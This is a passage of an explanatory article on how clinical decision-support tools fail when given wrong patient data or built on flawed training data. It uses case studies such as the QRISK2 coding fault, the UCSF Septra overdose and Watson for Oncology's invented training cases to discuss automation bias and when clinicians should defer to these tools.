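# Medical AI given bad data: how clinical tools fail, and when clinicians should defer to them

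## How clinical decision-support tools use patient data, and how the data go wrong

A clinical decision-support tool is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Hospitals and general practices use such tools to calculate drug doses, estimate the risk of a heart attack, pick out patients who are getting worse, read X-rays and, more recently, answer questions in plain language. The tools range from a few lines of arithmetic to large AI models. All depend on data that somebody measured, typed, coded or dictated, and they can give bad advice when those data are wrong.

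### What the tools take in and what they return

The simplest tools are fixed rules. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospital staff use to spot patients who may be deteriorating, gives up to three points for each of seven bedside observations and adds them up. A statistical risk model takes more fields from the record and calculates a probability, using weights that its developers estimated from past patients. For example, QRISK3, a calculator for English general practice, uses age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and existing diagnoses to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

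An image classifier takes the pixels of a scan or photograph and returns a number for each finding on its list, such as a collapsed lung. Tools that use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, take in notes, questions or recorded conversation and return text, which may be an answer, a summary or a draft of the consultation note. A tool that drafts consultation notes is called an AI scribe.

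Some decision-support tools follow fixed rules written by experts, and ideally a clinician can trace each rule to the evidence behind it. The behaviour of a machine-learning system depends on its training data, as Challen (2019) points out in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*. Such a system can therefore go wrong because of problems in its training data as well as in the patient's own data.

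### From the bedside to the decision

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a chest infection. His true breathing rate is 22 a minute, his blood oxygen saturation is 93%, his temperature is 38.4°C and his pulse is 95. His blood pressure is normal, he is alert and he needs no extra oxygen. On NEWS, he scores two points for breathing rate, two for oxygen saturation and one each for temperature and pulse. His total of six is above the warning trigger of five.

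A nurse counts the man's breaths with a watch. If she counts 20 a minute instead of 22, he loses two points, his total falls to four and no warning appears. Mistakes of this size are common. Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, showed 448 professionals in the Netherlands five videos of a volunteer breathing at fixed rates. For the video at 22 breaths a minute, one in ten gave a figure that would have scored zero. More than a third said they prefer to count for less than 30 seconds, and in a 15-second count, missing one breath lowers the rate by four a minute. Across all five videos, miscounts changed the NEWS points in 18.2% of measurements, more often upwards than downwards. On a similar rule, the Modified Early Warning Score, they changed the points in 37.1%. Many of these changes would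 not have moved a real patient's total across the warning threshold.

The oxygen figure comes from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists poor circulation, skin pigmentation, skin temperature and nail polish among the things that can distort the reading on its web page *Pulse Oximeters*. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five fingertip models with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. Even a difference this small can matter near a cut-off. The home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek help at 94%. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above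 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the model.

Errors can also enter when someone types in the numbers. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a triage nurse who entered a 17-month-old girl's weight as 25 kilograms instead of 25 pounds. The prescribing software calculated correctly from the wrong weight, and the girl went home on 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day, about twice the right dose. None of the staff who treated her noticed. After four doses, her mother, a medical student, spotted the wrong weight on the discharge papers. The child came to no serious harm.

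In *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016) analysed 1,291 reports of such errors, filed by Pennsylvania hospitals and clinics over seven years. In 300 of them, pounds and kilograms had been confused. Of the 1,291 errors, 966 reached the patient and 11 caused harm. The reports include only errors that someone noticed, so they don't show how often these errors occur.

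Clinicians' diagnoses are also converted into codes from a standard list, and many risk models use these codes as input. The codes can be wrong even in well-kept registries. *Erroneous data* (Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which 12% of the people in Denmark's diabetes registry did not have diabetes. Danish systems also pass data to one another automatically, and staff correct a record by adding a later note, so the wrong entry remains available to other tools. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (2026) cites a survey of more than 22,000 patients in which 21% reported an error in their notes, and 42% of those patients thought the error was serious.

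QRISK3 calculates a patient's cardiovascular risk even when some of the fields it needs are empty. According to *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025), it treats a patient with no smoking entry as a non-smoker and one with no diabetes record as free of diabetes, and it estimates a missing blood pressure from age and sex. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), an earlier study of the QRISK calculator, also describes it filling gaps with averages. These defaults are sensible for a population but can be badly wrong for an individual, such as a heavy smoker who was never asked about smoking. The software around a formula can also fail. In 2016, English general practices learned of such a failure in a heart-risk calculator in their record system.

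The last stages are the score, the threshold and the clinician. A small error can change whether a patient's score crosses the threshold, but only if the true score is near it. If the man's true total had been twelve, a miscount of two breaths would not have moved him below the threshold. Because his recorded total is four, the doctor sees a low score on the screen and has to decide whether to believe it.

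### The kinds of fault

Reviews of data quality usually sort faults by dimension. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) lists seven, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and timeliness. For someone using a tool, it is more useful to know where a fault occurs. An input fault is an error in the data a working tool receives about a patient. A training fault is an error in the examples, measurements or target that developers used to build the tool. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or records used to build a tool and those it is now used on, and it can cause harm even when every entry is correct.

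| Fault | Where it sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | Input | Bailey and colleagues describe a scale that read 10 kg low, from which a nurse dosed a blood thinner. |
| Wrong code or unit | Input | A physician records a patient's 160 pounds as 160 kg. |
| Missing or late data | Input | A new weight reaches the patient's record but not the pharmacy's dosing system. |
| False text in a note | Input | An AI scribe writes up a physical examination after a telephone call. |
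| Wrong label | Training | Developers teach a model to predict diabetes from a registry that includes people without it. |
| Unrepresentative examples | Training | A skin-cancer classifier learns almost entirely from photographs of pale skin. |
| Distribution shift | Between training and use | A hospital buys a new scanner, and its images look unlike those the classifier learned from. |

A label is the outcome recorded in the training data, which a model learns to predict. Labels can be too poor to use. *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records* (2021) found that in the Australian records it examined, the data on the outcome and two of the predictors were unfit for building a model. A related fault is label leakage, in which a model uses data that already reveal the answer. For instance, a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders is relying on a doctor's existing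 suspicion of sepsis. This weakness came up in the sepsis model of Epic, a record-software company.

An error in a tool's training data has different effects from an error in a patient's record. Kristiansen and colleagues note that a large training set with random errors can still produce a tool that performs well on average. A false diagnosis in one patient's record doesn't average out, and the tool may err on that patient every time until the entry is removed.

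A change in record-keeping can cause distribution shift. Blank fields are often informative, because clinicians may not have ordered a test if they weren't worried about the patient, and models learn to use the blanks. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for routine checks because their performance reviews depend on it. The pattern the model relied on is then no longer informative.

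False text in notes is the newest problem in the table and may be growing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. Of these notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The 31.3% figure calls for some caution, because the share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. The invented examinations are harder to dispute, and any tool that later processes such a note will treat them as findings.

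### Why the tool usually gives no sign

Software can check for implausible values. Bokser recommends an alert at the moment of entry, which would have caught the toddler's weight. On the World Health Organization's growth charts, the 98th percentile for a girl of 17 months is 12.9 kg, about half of what the nurse typed. The same kind of check would miss the miscounted breathing rate, because 20 breaths a minute is plausible and the software has no other information about whether the nurse counted properly. It would also miss a default blood pressure and a fluent sentence about a rash.

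A typical learned classifier has to assign every input to the findings on its list, which has no entry for an unusable recording. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026), a review of AI that reads heart tracings, describes models that return a confident wrong answer when the electrodes are misplaced or the recording is full of noise. It calls many of these failures "silent" because the clinician sees only a probability, with no indication of how far to trust it.

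The obvious remedy is abstention, in which a tool withholds its output when it is unsure or the input looks unsuitable. *Generalization* (2024) argues that a model needs to "know what it doesn't know". But *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveyed 101 studies of models that classify a scan by its similarity to stored examples, and found that only four explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs.

### Bad data or a bad model

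Clinicians can tell whether the data were at fault by correcting them and running the tool again. With the toddler's true weight, the same software gives the right dose, so the data were at fault. If the answer is still wrong, the fault lies in the model or in its fit to this patient. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) describes an example involving two chest X-ray classifiers. The one that was better at detecting collapsed lung on one dataset was worse on another, even though the images were sound. One of the models had apparently learned to look at the upper right lung, and it did so with high confidence even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

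The distinction matters because different people can fix each problem. A nurse can reweigh a child, but only a developer or a purchaser can replace a model. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) treats improper input and a non-robust model as separate causes of a faulty prediction, and scores each by multiplying ratings for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. The non-robust model scores 240 and improper input only 30, largely because the paper rates bad input as much easier to detect (3 against 10). These ratings are estimates, and the detection rating for bad input seems fair for a weight of 400 kg but too optimistic for a breathing rate that is off by two breaths a minute.

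### Measuring how accurate a tool is

Developers describe a tool's accuracy with four measures. In an invented example, the tool gives each of ten patients a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags anyone who scores 50 or above.

| Patient | Score | Flagged | Truly ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 81 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 74 | Yes | No |
| D | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 55 | Yes | No |
| F | 38 | No | No |
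| G | 31 | No | Yes |
| H | 22 | No | No |
| I | 15 | No | No |
| J | 6 | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the tool flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of well patients it leaves unflagged, here four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here three of five, or 60%. Moving the threshold improves one measure but worsens another. At 30, the tool would catch G, who is ill, but also flag F, who is well.

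The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random well one. It does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, four ill and six well patients make 24 pairs of one ill and one well patient. If the ill patient has the higher score in 20 of those pairs, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

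PPV depends heavily on how common the illness is. If only 40 of 1,000 patients are ill, this tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 30 ill people and 320 well ones, so its PPV drops to 9%. Challen cites early results from a 2019 study of the Apple Watch in which follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of its alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Some of the other alerts may have been correct, since the condition comes and goes.

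None of these measures is designed to detect errors in the input data. If a bad reading lowers D's score from 63 to 45, D goes home ill, but the AUROC only falls from 0.83 to 0.79, a change few people would remark on.

### Automation bias, deference and override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. Bokser blames a form of it, "automation complacency", for the toddler's overdose. He suspects that a doctor who had to write "25 kilograms" by hand might have looked again at the child.

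A clinician defers to a tool when she follows its recommendation against her own judgement. The toddler's doctors probably had no judgement to set aside, because they had formed no view of the dose apart from the computer's. A doctor defers if she thinks the man with the chest infection looks very ill but sends him back to the waiting room because he scores four. She overrides the tool if she rejects the reassuring score and calls for help. She would be right to override it this time because the nurse miscounted, but on another day the count could be correct and her impression wrong.

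The wrong score harms the man only if someone acts on it, and leaving him in the waiting room because no alarm sounded counts as acting on it. That is why the questions of how these tools fail and when clinicians should defer to them belong together.

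## Incident reports: wrong patient data reaching a working tool

The calculator failure that English general practices learned of in 2016 was in QRISK2, the version before QRISK3. Its formula was sound, but the record system had been giving it wrong data about some patients, possibly for seven years. Hospitals, regulators and journalists have documented several more cases in which a tool worked as designed on wrong data. These cases show that input faults reach patients, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much harm results.

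### A heart-risk calculator that read the wrong codes

When a GP opens the QRISK2 calculator inside SystmOne, TPP's record system, the software fills in most of the form by searching the patient's record for the codes for diabetes, kidney disease and other conditions. QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so somebody had to match the two sets. According to TPP's explanation in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes were missing before TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, and the matching then introduced further errors. A GP could therefore record a diagnosis correctly without the formula receiving it.

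TPP found the errors in April 2016 and asked GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated. David Geddes of NHS England wrote in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error* that scores calculated in SystmOne since 2009 might be wrong if the software had filled in the form from the record, or if a practice had produced them in bulk to search for high-risk patients. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version, so the fault was in the input.

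A missed code could change a patient's treatment. Suppose a 58-year-old man has rheumatoid arthritis, which QRISK2 counts as a risk factor. Without the arthritis, his chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years would be 8%. If it multiplies his risk by about 1.4, his true risk is about 11%. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends offering a statin to people above 10% if lifestyle changes haven't worked or aren't suitable. If SystmOne doesn't recognise the code for his arthritis, the screen shows 8%, which is plausible for a man his age, so his GP has no reason to bring up statins.

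Until 2014 the threshold for statins was 20%, so the same error would have made no difference to this man before then. The patients at risk in those years were those with true scores close to 20%.

Other scores were too high, and those errors were harder to correct. These patients might have started a statin without needing one. Statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so recalculating the score later doesn't show what it would have been without the drug. Geddes's letter advised GPs to admit this to patients and let them choose between staying on the statin and trying to do without it, with a new score every year.

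NHS England's clinical directors sorted the patients who needed a review into four groups, the most urgent first:

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or the patient has a condition that calls for statins whatever the score |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | Between 10% and 20% |
| 3 | On a statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
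| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The man with arthritis belongs in the second group.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. It expected GPs to deal with most of them at their desks and said that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to be seen. The medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2016), accepted that some scores were too high and others too low, but judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low.

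That judgement is reasonable for the group as a whole, since tests had suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. But it was an estimate of likely harm made within weeks of the discovery. None of these documents includes a count of heart attacks and strokes among patients whose scores had been too low. Such a count would be hard to make because the new scores used current records. Some patients were several years older than when their GP first calculated the score, so part of any rise was due to age.

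### Alerts that went quiet

Codes also caused trouble at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. Its record system reminded doctors when a patient had been on the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for 40.

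The fault was hard to see because the number of reminders fell gradually. Wright, Hickman and colleagues explain in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) that patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the reminder still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system when the reminder didn't appear for test patients who should have triggered it. Staff fixed the fault the next day.

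Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing reminders by fitting a trend line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, adjusted for weekends. The line predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. One patient can trigger the same reminder many times, so fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder. The researchers don't report how many did, or whether any of them developed thyroid disease that a test would have caught.

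The team then drew the same graph for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd shapes. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, a test that Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, concerning the child's sex and smoking status. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the rule could never be true. No data had changed in this case. The change log had no entry for the edit, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it. They estimate that the hospital lost 176,708 reminders in 850 days.

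Two other faults at the Brigham produced too many alerts, and doctors complained almost at once. One was an input fault. The system relied on an outside service to identify antiplatelets, the group of drugs that includes aspirin. After a server restart, the service stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet. The alert then recommended starting an antiplatelet for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one, and it appeared about 69,600 more times than expected in 19 days. The other fault came from a software upgrade, after which the system recommended a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy.

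Doctors seldom notice a missing alert, though they do notice absurd ones. Of the two silent faults, one lasted more than two years and the other more than three. This is serious because hospitals mostly depend on their staff to spot faults. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 had seen one caused by a change in codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only nine had found any through ongoing tests. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users.

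The 29 respondents chose to answer an email sent to a professional mailing list, so the proportions may not hold for hospitals in general. But the pattern seems common. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues found similar faults across several organisations and record systems, again including updates to code sets. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (2022), Wright, Nelson and colleagues collected nine cases involving the field that records how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some of those faults produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

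A false alert led staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to a much larger fault. The VA had moved five medical centres to a new record system from Oracle Health, while 166 kept the old one. Every drug in the VA has an identifying number. When a veteran from a new-system centre visited an old-system one, the old software fetched the numbers of that veteran's drugs from a shared database and checked any new prescription against them for dangerous combinations.

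*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes a coding error that attached the wrong numbers to some mail-order prescriptions from October 2020. Patients received the right drugs, but the database listed different ones. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at a centre still using the old records system received a warning about two drugs that don't interact. Staff traced the cause the same day, and Oracle Health corrected its software within a week.

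The correction didn't repair the entries already in the database. The VA eventually decided to let them lapse as the prescriptions expired, so in December 2023 the data of about 120,000 patients were still wrong. Some 67,000 of those patients had also received prescriptions at old-system centres, and the VA did not know whether any had come to harm. Investigators had also found other faults that lost, duplicated or garbled drug and allergy records. The VA couldn't work out whom these had affected, so it classed about 250,000 people as at risk. The inspector general describes one patient whose care was influenced by the bad data, a person with adrenal insufficiency (a shortage of vital hormones) who did not receive a lifesaving drug on admission to an old-system hospital.

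Oracle Health had tested the connection before use, following a plan the VA devised. The plan covered sending data to the database, but not checking that the data were accurate when a clinician at the other end opened them. Once the fault was known, the VA asked clinicians to check for interactions by hand, in patients who often take ten or twenty drugs. It had no way to confirm that clinicians had received the request. VA OIG made nine recommendations, including correcting the data and telling patients about the risk. It now lists all nine as implemented, the last in August 2025.

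### A 39-fold overdose

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and took an antibiotic, Septra, to prevent infections. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets instead of one, even though the hospital's software worked as designed at each step. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from his account.

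The first order was harmless. The figures come from part of Wachter's account, reprinted on the blog Isegoria. The boy's doctor ordered 5 mg of Septra per kilogram of body weight, and the computer multiplied that by his weight, 38.6 kg, to get 193 mg. Septra tablets contain 160 mg, so the obvious dose was one tablet.

According to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of the book on O'Reilly's site, a pharmacist at the hospital had to approve each doctor's order before it went to a nurse. In this case the pharmacist noticed the mismatch between 193 mg and 160 mg. Hospital policy allowed him to approve a difference of up to 5%, and this one was larger, so he asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 mg. The check worked as the hospital intended, but it also made the error possible.

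The doctor typed 160 into an order that could be in milligrams or milligrams per kilogram, and the unit box was set to milligrams per kilogram. The computer multiplied 160 by the patient's weight, 38.6 kg, and got 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets. Wachter points out, in a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *The Overdose*, that the designers could have left the box blank and forced the doctor to choose. A default saves a click on every order, but it gives no reminder to someone who forgets to check the unit.

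The software did warn of an overdose, but by Wachter's account the doctor and then the pharmacist each clicked past a warning. Both were used to frequent warnings that didn't matter, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The order the pharmacist approved also contained the number he had asked for, 160.

The order then went to a robot in the pharmacy. UCSF (2011) had announced that its new robots made no errors in their first 350,000 doses. This time too, the robot packed what the order called for, which was 38½ tablets as a single dose. Rough Type, another blog that discusses the case, argues that a pharmacist or technician counting out the tablets would almost certainly have stopped. The hospital had removed the step in which a pharmacist checked the robot's work.

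The last check was the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) describes her looking at the pile of tablets and thinking the dose seemed like a lot. She considered asking the nurse in charge, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme and gave him the tablets. He swallowed them all. Just after midnight he complained of numbness and tingling all over, and he later had a seizure but survived.

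The barcode scan could not have caught this mistake, because it compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, and the robot had filled the order exactly. Only a person or the dose warning could have caught an order that didn't suit the patient, and two people had already dismissed the warning. Unlike the staff who treated the toddler with the wrong weight, this nurse had her own view about the dose, but she gave it up when a second machine's result matched the first's. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, a doctor's commentary on the case, blames a culture in which staff don't question the computer. That may be right, but it was also quicker and less awkward for a junior nurse to scan a barcode than to interrupt a busy superior.

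### Dogs' prescriptions and false glucose readings

An accurate record can also concern the wrong patient. Most American states use software from Appriss, now Bamboo Health, to track prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. The company's NarxCare product turns a patient's prescription history into scores for the risk of misuse or overdose. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) tells the story of a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining. In July 2020 a Michigan hospital stopped her pain relief and discharged her after a staff member mentioned the high scores in her chart. Her gynaecologist then dropped her, citing a NarxCare report.

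The patient had two sick dogs, and vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, some in large doses. Such prescriptions go under the owner's name, so in the software's data she may have looked like someone collecting dangerous drugs from many doctors.

State rules show how this could happen. NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, tells pharmacies to report a pet's prescription under the owner's name and date of birth, with a two-digit code to mark the patient as an animal. Prescriptions marked this way don't count towards the owner's score, according to the Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions*. Under rules like these, a pharmacy that enters the wrong code could add a dog's barbiturates to its owner's history. Michigan's rules in 2020 may have been different, and the explanation for this woman's score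 is her own best guess. She also took a sedative herself, which raises the risk of an overdose in someone on opioids, so part of the score may have been right. Appriss said it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to push up a score, but its formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can check.

Bamboo Health refers patients who dispute the data to their state's programme. It also says that clinicians should not refuse a drug because of the scores alone. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because most states require doctors to consult the database before prescribing these drugs, and a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score may worry about prosecution. When WIRED published its article, the woman was still trying to clear her record.

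The case with by far the most reported injuries involves Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which track the glucose of people with diabetes and send the readings to a phone or a handheld reader. Some sensors gave readings below the true level. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* explains that a person who trusts false low readings over a long period may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin, both of which raise glucose further. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

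The people who acted on these readings were usually patients at home without a clinician. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how doctors and nurses respond to bad data, although clinicians do use the same readings to adjust treatment over the longer term. Some of the "associated" injuries may also have had other causes, since people with diabetes have dangerous swings in glucose even when their sensors work. The recall notice gives no estimate of how many would have happened anyway.

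The notice tells patients to test their blood with an ordinary glucose meter whenever the sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. This rule is useful because a person with very high glucose may feel ill and can get a second measurement in a minute. The GP looking at a score of 8% could also have checked it by entering the data by hand, but the patient felt no different and the GP had no reason to check.

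### What reports of harm can't settle

The number of reports like these is not a reliable measure of danger. A Reuters special report of February 2026, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found that at least 1,401 reports sent to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 concerned products on the agency's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of those reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others concern devices that contain AI, but the fault might be something like a broken cable. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

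A report can also look different after investigation. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed an event in only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but would not fully explain what went wrong in each. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

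The Reuters report describes TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those reports, the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, are suing and blame the AI.

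Nobody has publicly established that AI or bad data caused the injuries, and the rise in reports isn't enough to show it. The figures don't include how many operations used TruDi in each period, and surgeons may report more readily once they have heard of a problem. A wrong position on the screen could come from the new software or from input faults, such as poor tracking of the instrument or a bad match between the scan and the patient's head. Surgeons also injured arteries in sinus operations long before this technology existed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is "no credible evidence" of a link between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Acclarent has denied the allegations in court and says it only distributed the device. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and some key records are under court seal.

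Even if every known incident were perfectly investigated, the record would have two large gaps. The first is faults that go unnoticed. The amiodarone reminder fault was found because a researcher happened to pick that reminder for a demonstration, and the fault in the veterans' data because a wrong number happened to produce a false warning. Similar faults presumably remain undiscovered. The second gap is faults from a tool's development, which are even harder to find through incidents because they may leave no single bad entry to trace. The evidence about Watson for Oncology, IBM's tool for recommending cancer treatment, came from leaked documents.

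Incident reports also miss many cases in which people trusted a tool too little, and this gap matters more for deciding when to defer. When a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient gets worse, the record usually shows a sick patient who deteriorated, and no one files a report about the software. The reports that do get filed are about people trusting a tool too much. A clinician who read only this section might therefore decide to override every alert, which would be a bad mistake if most of those alerts are right.

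Better reporting would help with some of this. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, extended its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, says that healthcare had no central system for tracking such errors. Reporting near misses is valuable because they include mistakes that a clinician caught in time, which a hospital can learn from before anyone is harmed.

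ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are the impressions of managers, who hear about only some of what happens on the wards, and 35% were unsure. A reporting network can't do much to reduce that uncertainty, because staff can report only the errors they notice.

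## Document leaks and record audits: tools built on the wrong examples or measurements

Leaked company documents can reveal faults from a tool's development that incident reports miss, because they can show how developers built the tool and what they knew about its errors. Researchers have found other such faults by auditing records, comparing a tool's output with what happened to thousands of patients.

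### Invented patients in Watson for Oncology

In 2012, IBM began training Watson for Oncology, its tool for recommending cancer treatment, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer centre in New York. By 2018 it had customers in 230 hospitals around the world.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides from two presentations that Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM Watson Health, gave in the summer of 2017. According to the slides, the training cases were "synthetic", meaning MSK doctors had made up the patients. One or two doctors for each type of cancer taught the system which treatment to recommend. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without advice from statisticians.

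IBM gave the public a different impression. In February 2017, its website referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice president said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

One slide gave the example of a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding and carries an official warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. The man's data had no errors, so correcting his record could not have fixed the advice.

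MSK replied that it believed this recommendation came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. IBM said it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the past year, which added national treatment guidelines. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that IBM also told Fortune the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". STAT saw only parts of the slides and found no mention of harm in them, which does not establish Morris's claim that no patients were harmed.

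The slides are good evidence of what IBM's managers knew, since a company has little reason to invent complaints about its own product. But it is hard to tell from them how often Watson was wrong, because they mention "multiple examples" of unsafe advice and STAT doesn't report how many recommendations anyone had checked.

MSK also had a reasonable argument for using invented patients. Cancer treatment changes quickly, so a model trained on old records would learn to recommend old treatments. Some experts told STAT that invented cases could work if they resembled real patients. The small number of doctors supplying the answers was a more serious problem. An oncologist abroad who deferred to Watson was following the judgment of one or two doctors in New York, whose choices sometimes departed from national guidelines. Doctors in several countries complained that the advice didn't suit their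 patients.

IBM promoted Watson with studies of "concordance", or how often it agreed with oncologists. Norden said in one presentation that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely. Agreement is also a weak test because it doesn't show who was right when the tool and the doctors disagreed. Advisory Board's briefing for hospital managers, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, suggests that they ask sellers to prove a tool on their hospital's own data before committing to it.

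IBM has since left this business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and software to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The products named in the announcement did not include Watson for Oncology.

### When spending stands in for illness

A tool trained on a huge number of real patients can also fail if its label is a poor measure of what its users care about. Many American health systems run programs that offer extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programs are limited, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that it applies this type of software to about 200 million people a year.

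Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a leading risk-prediction algorithm at a large academic hospital. They used the scores, input data and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

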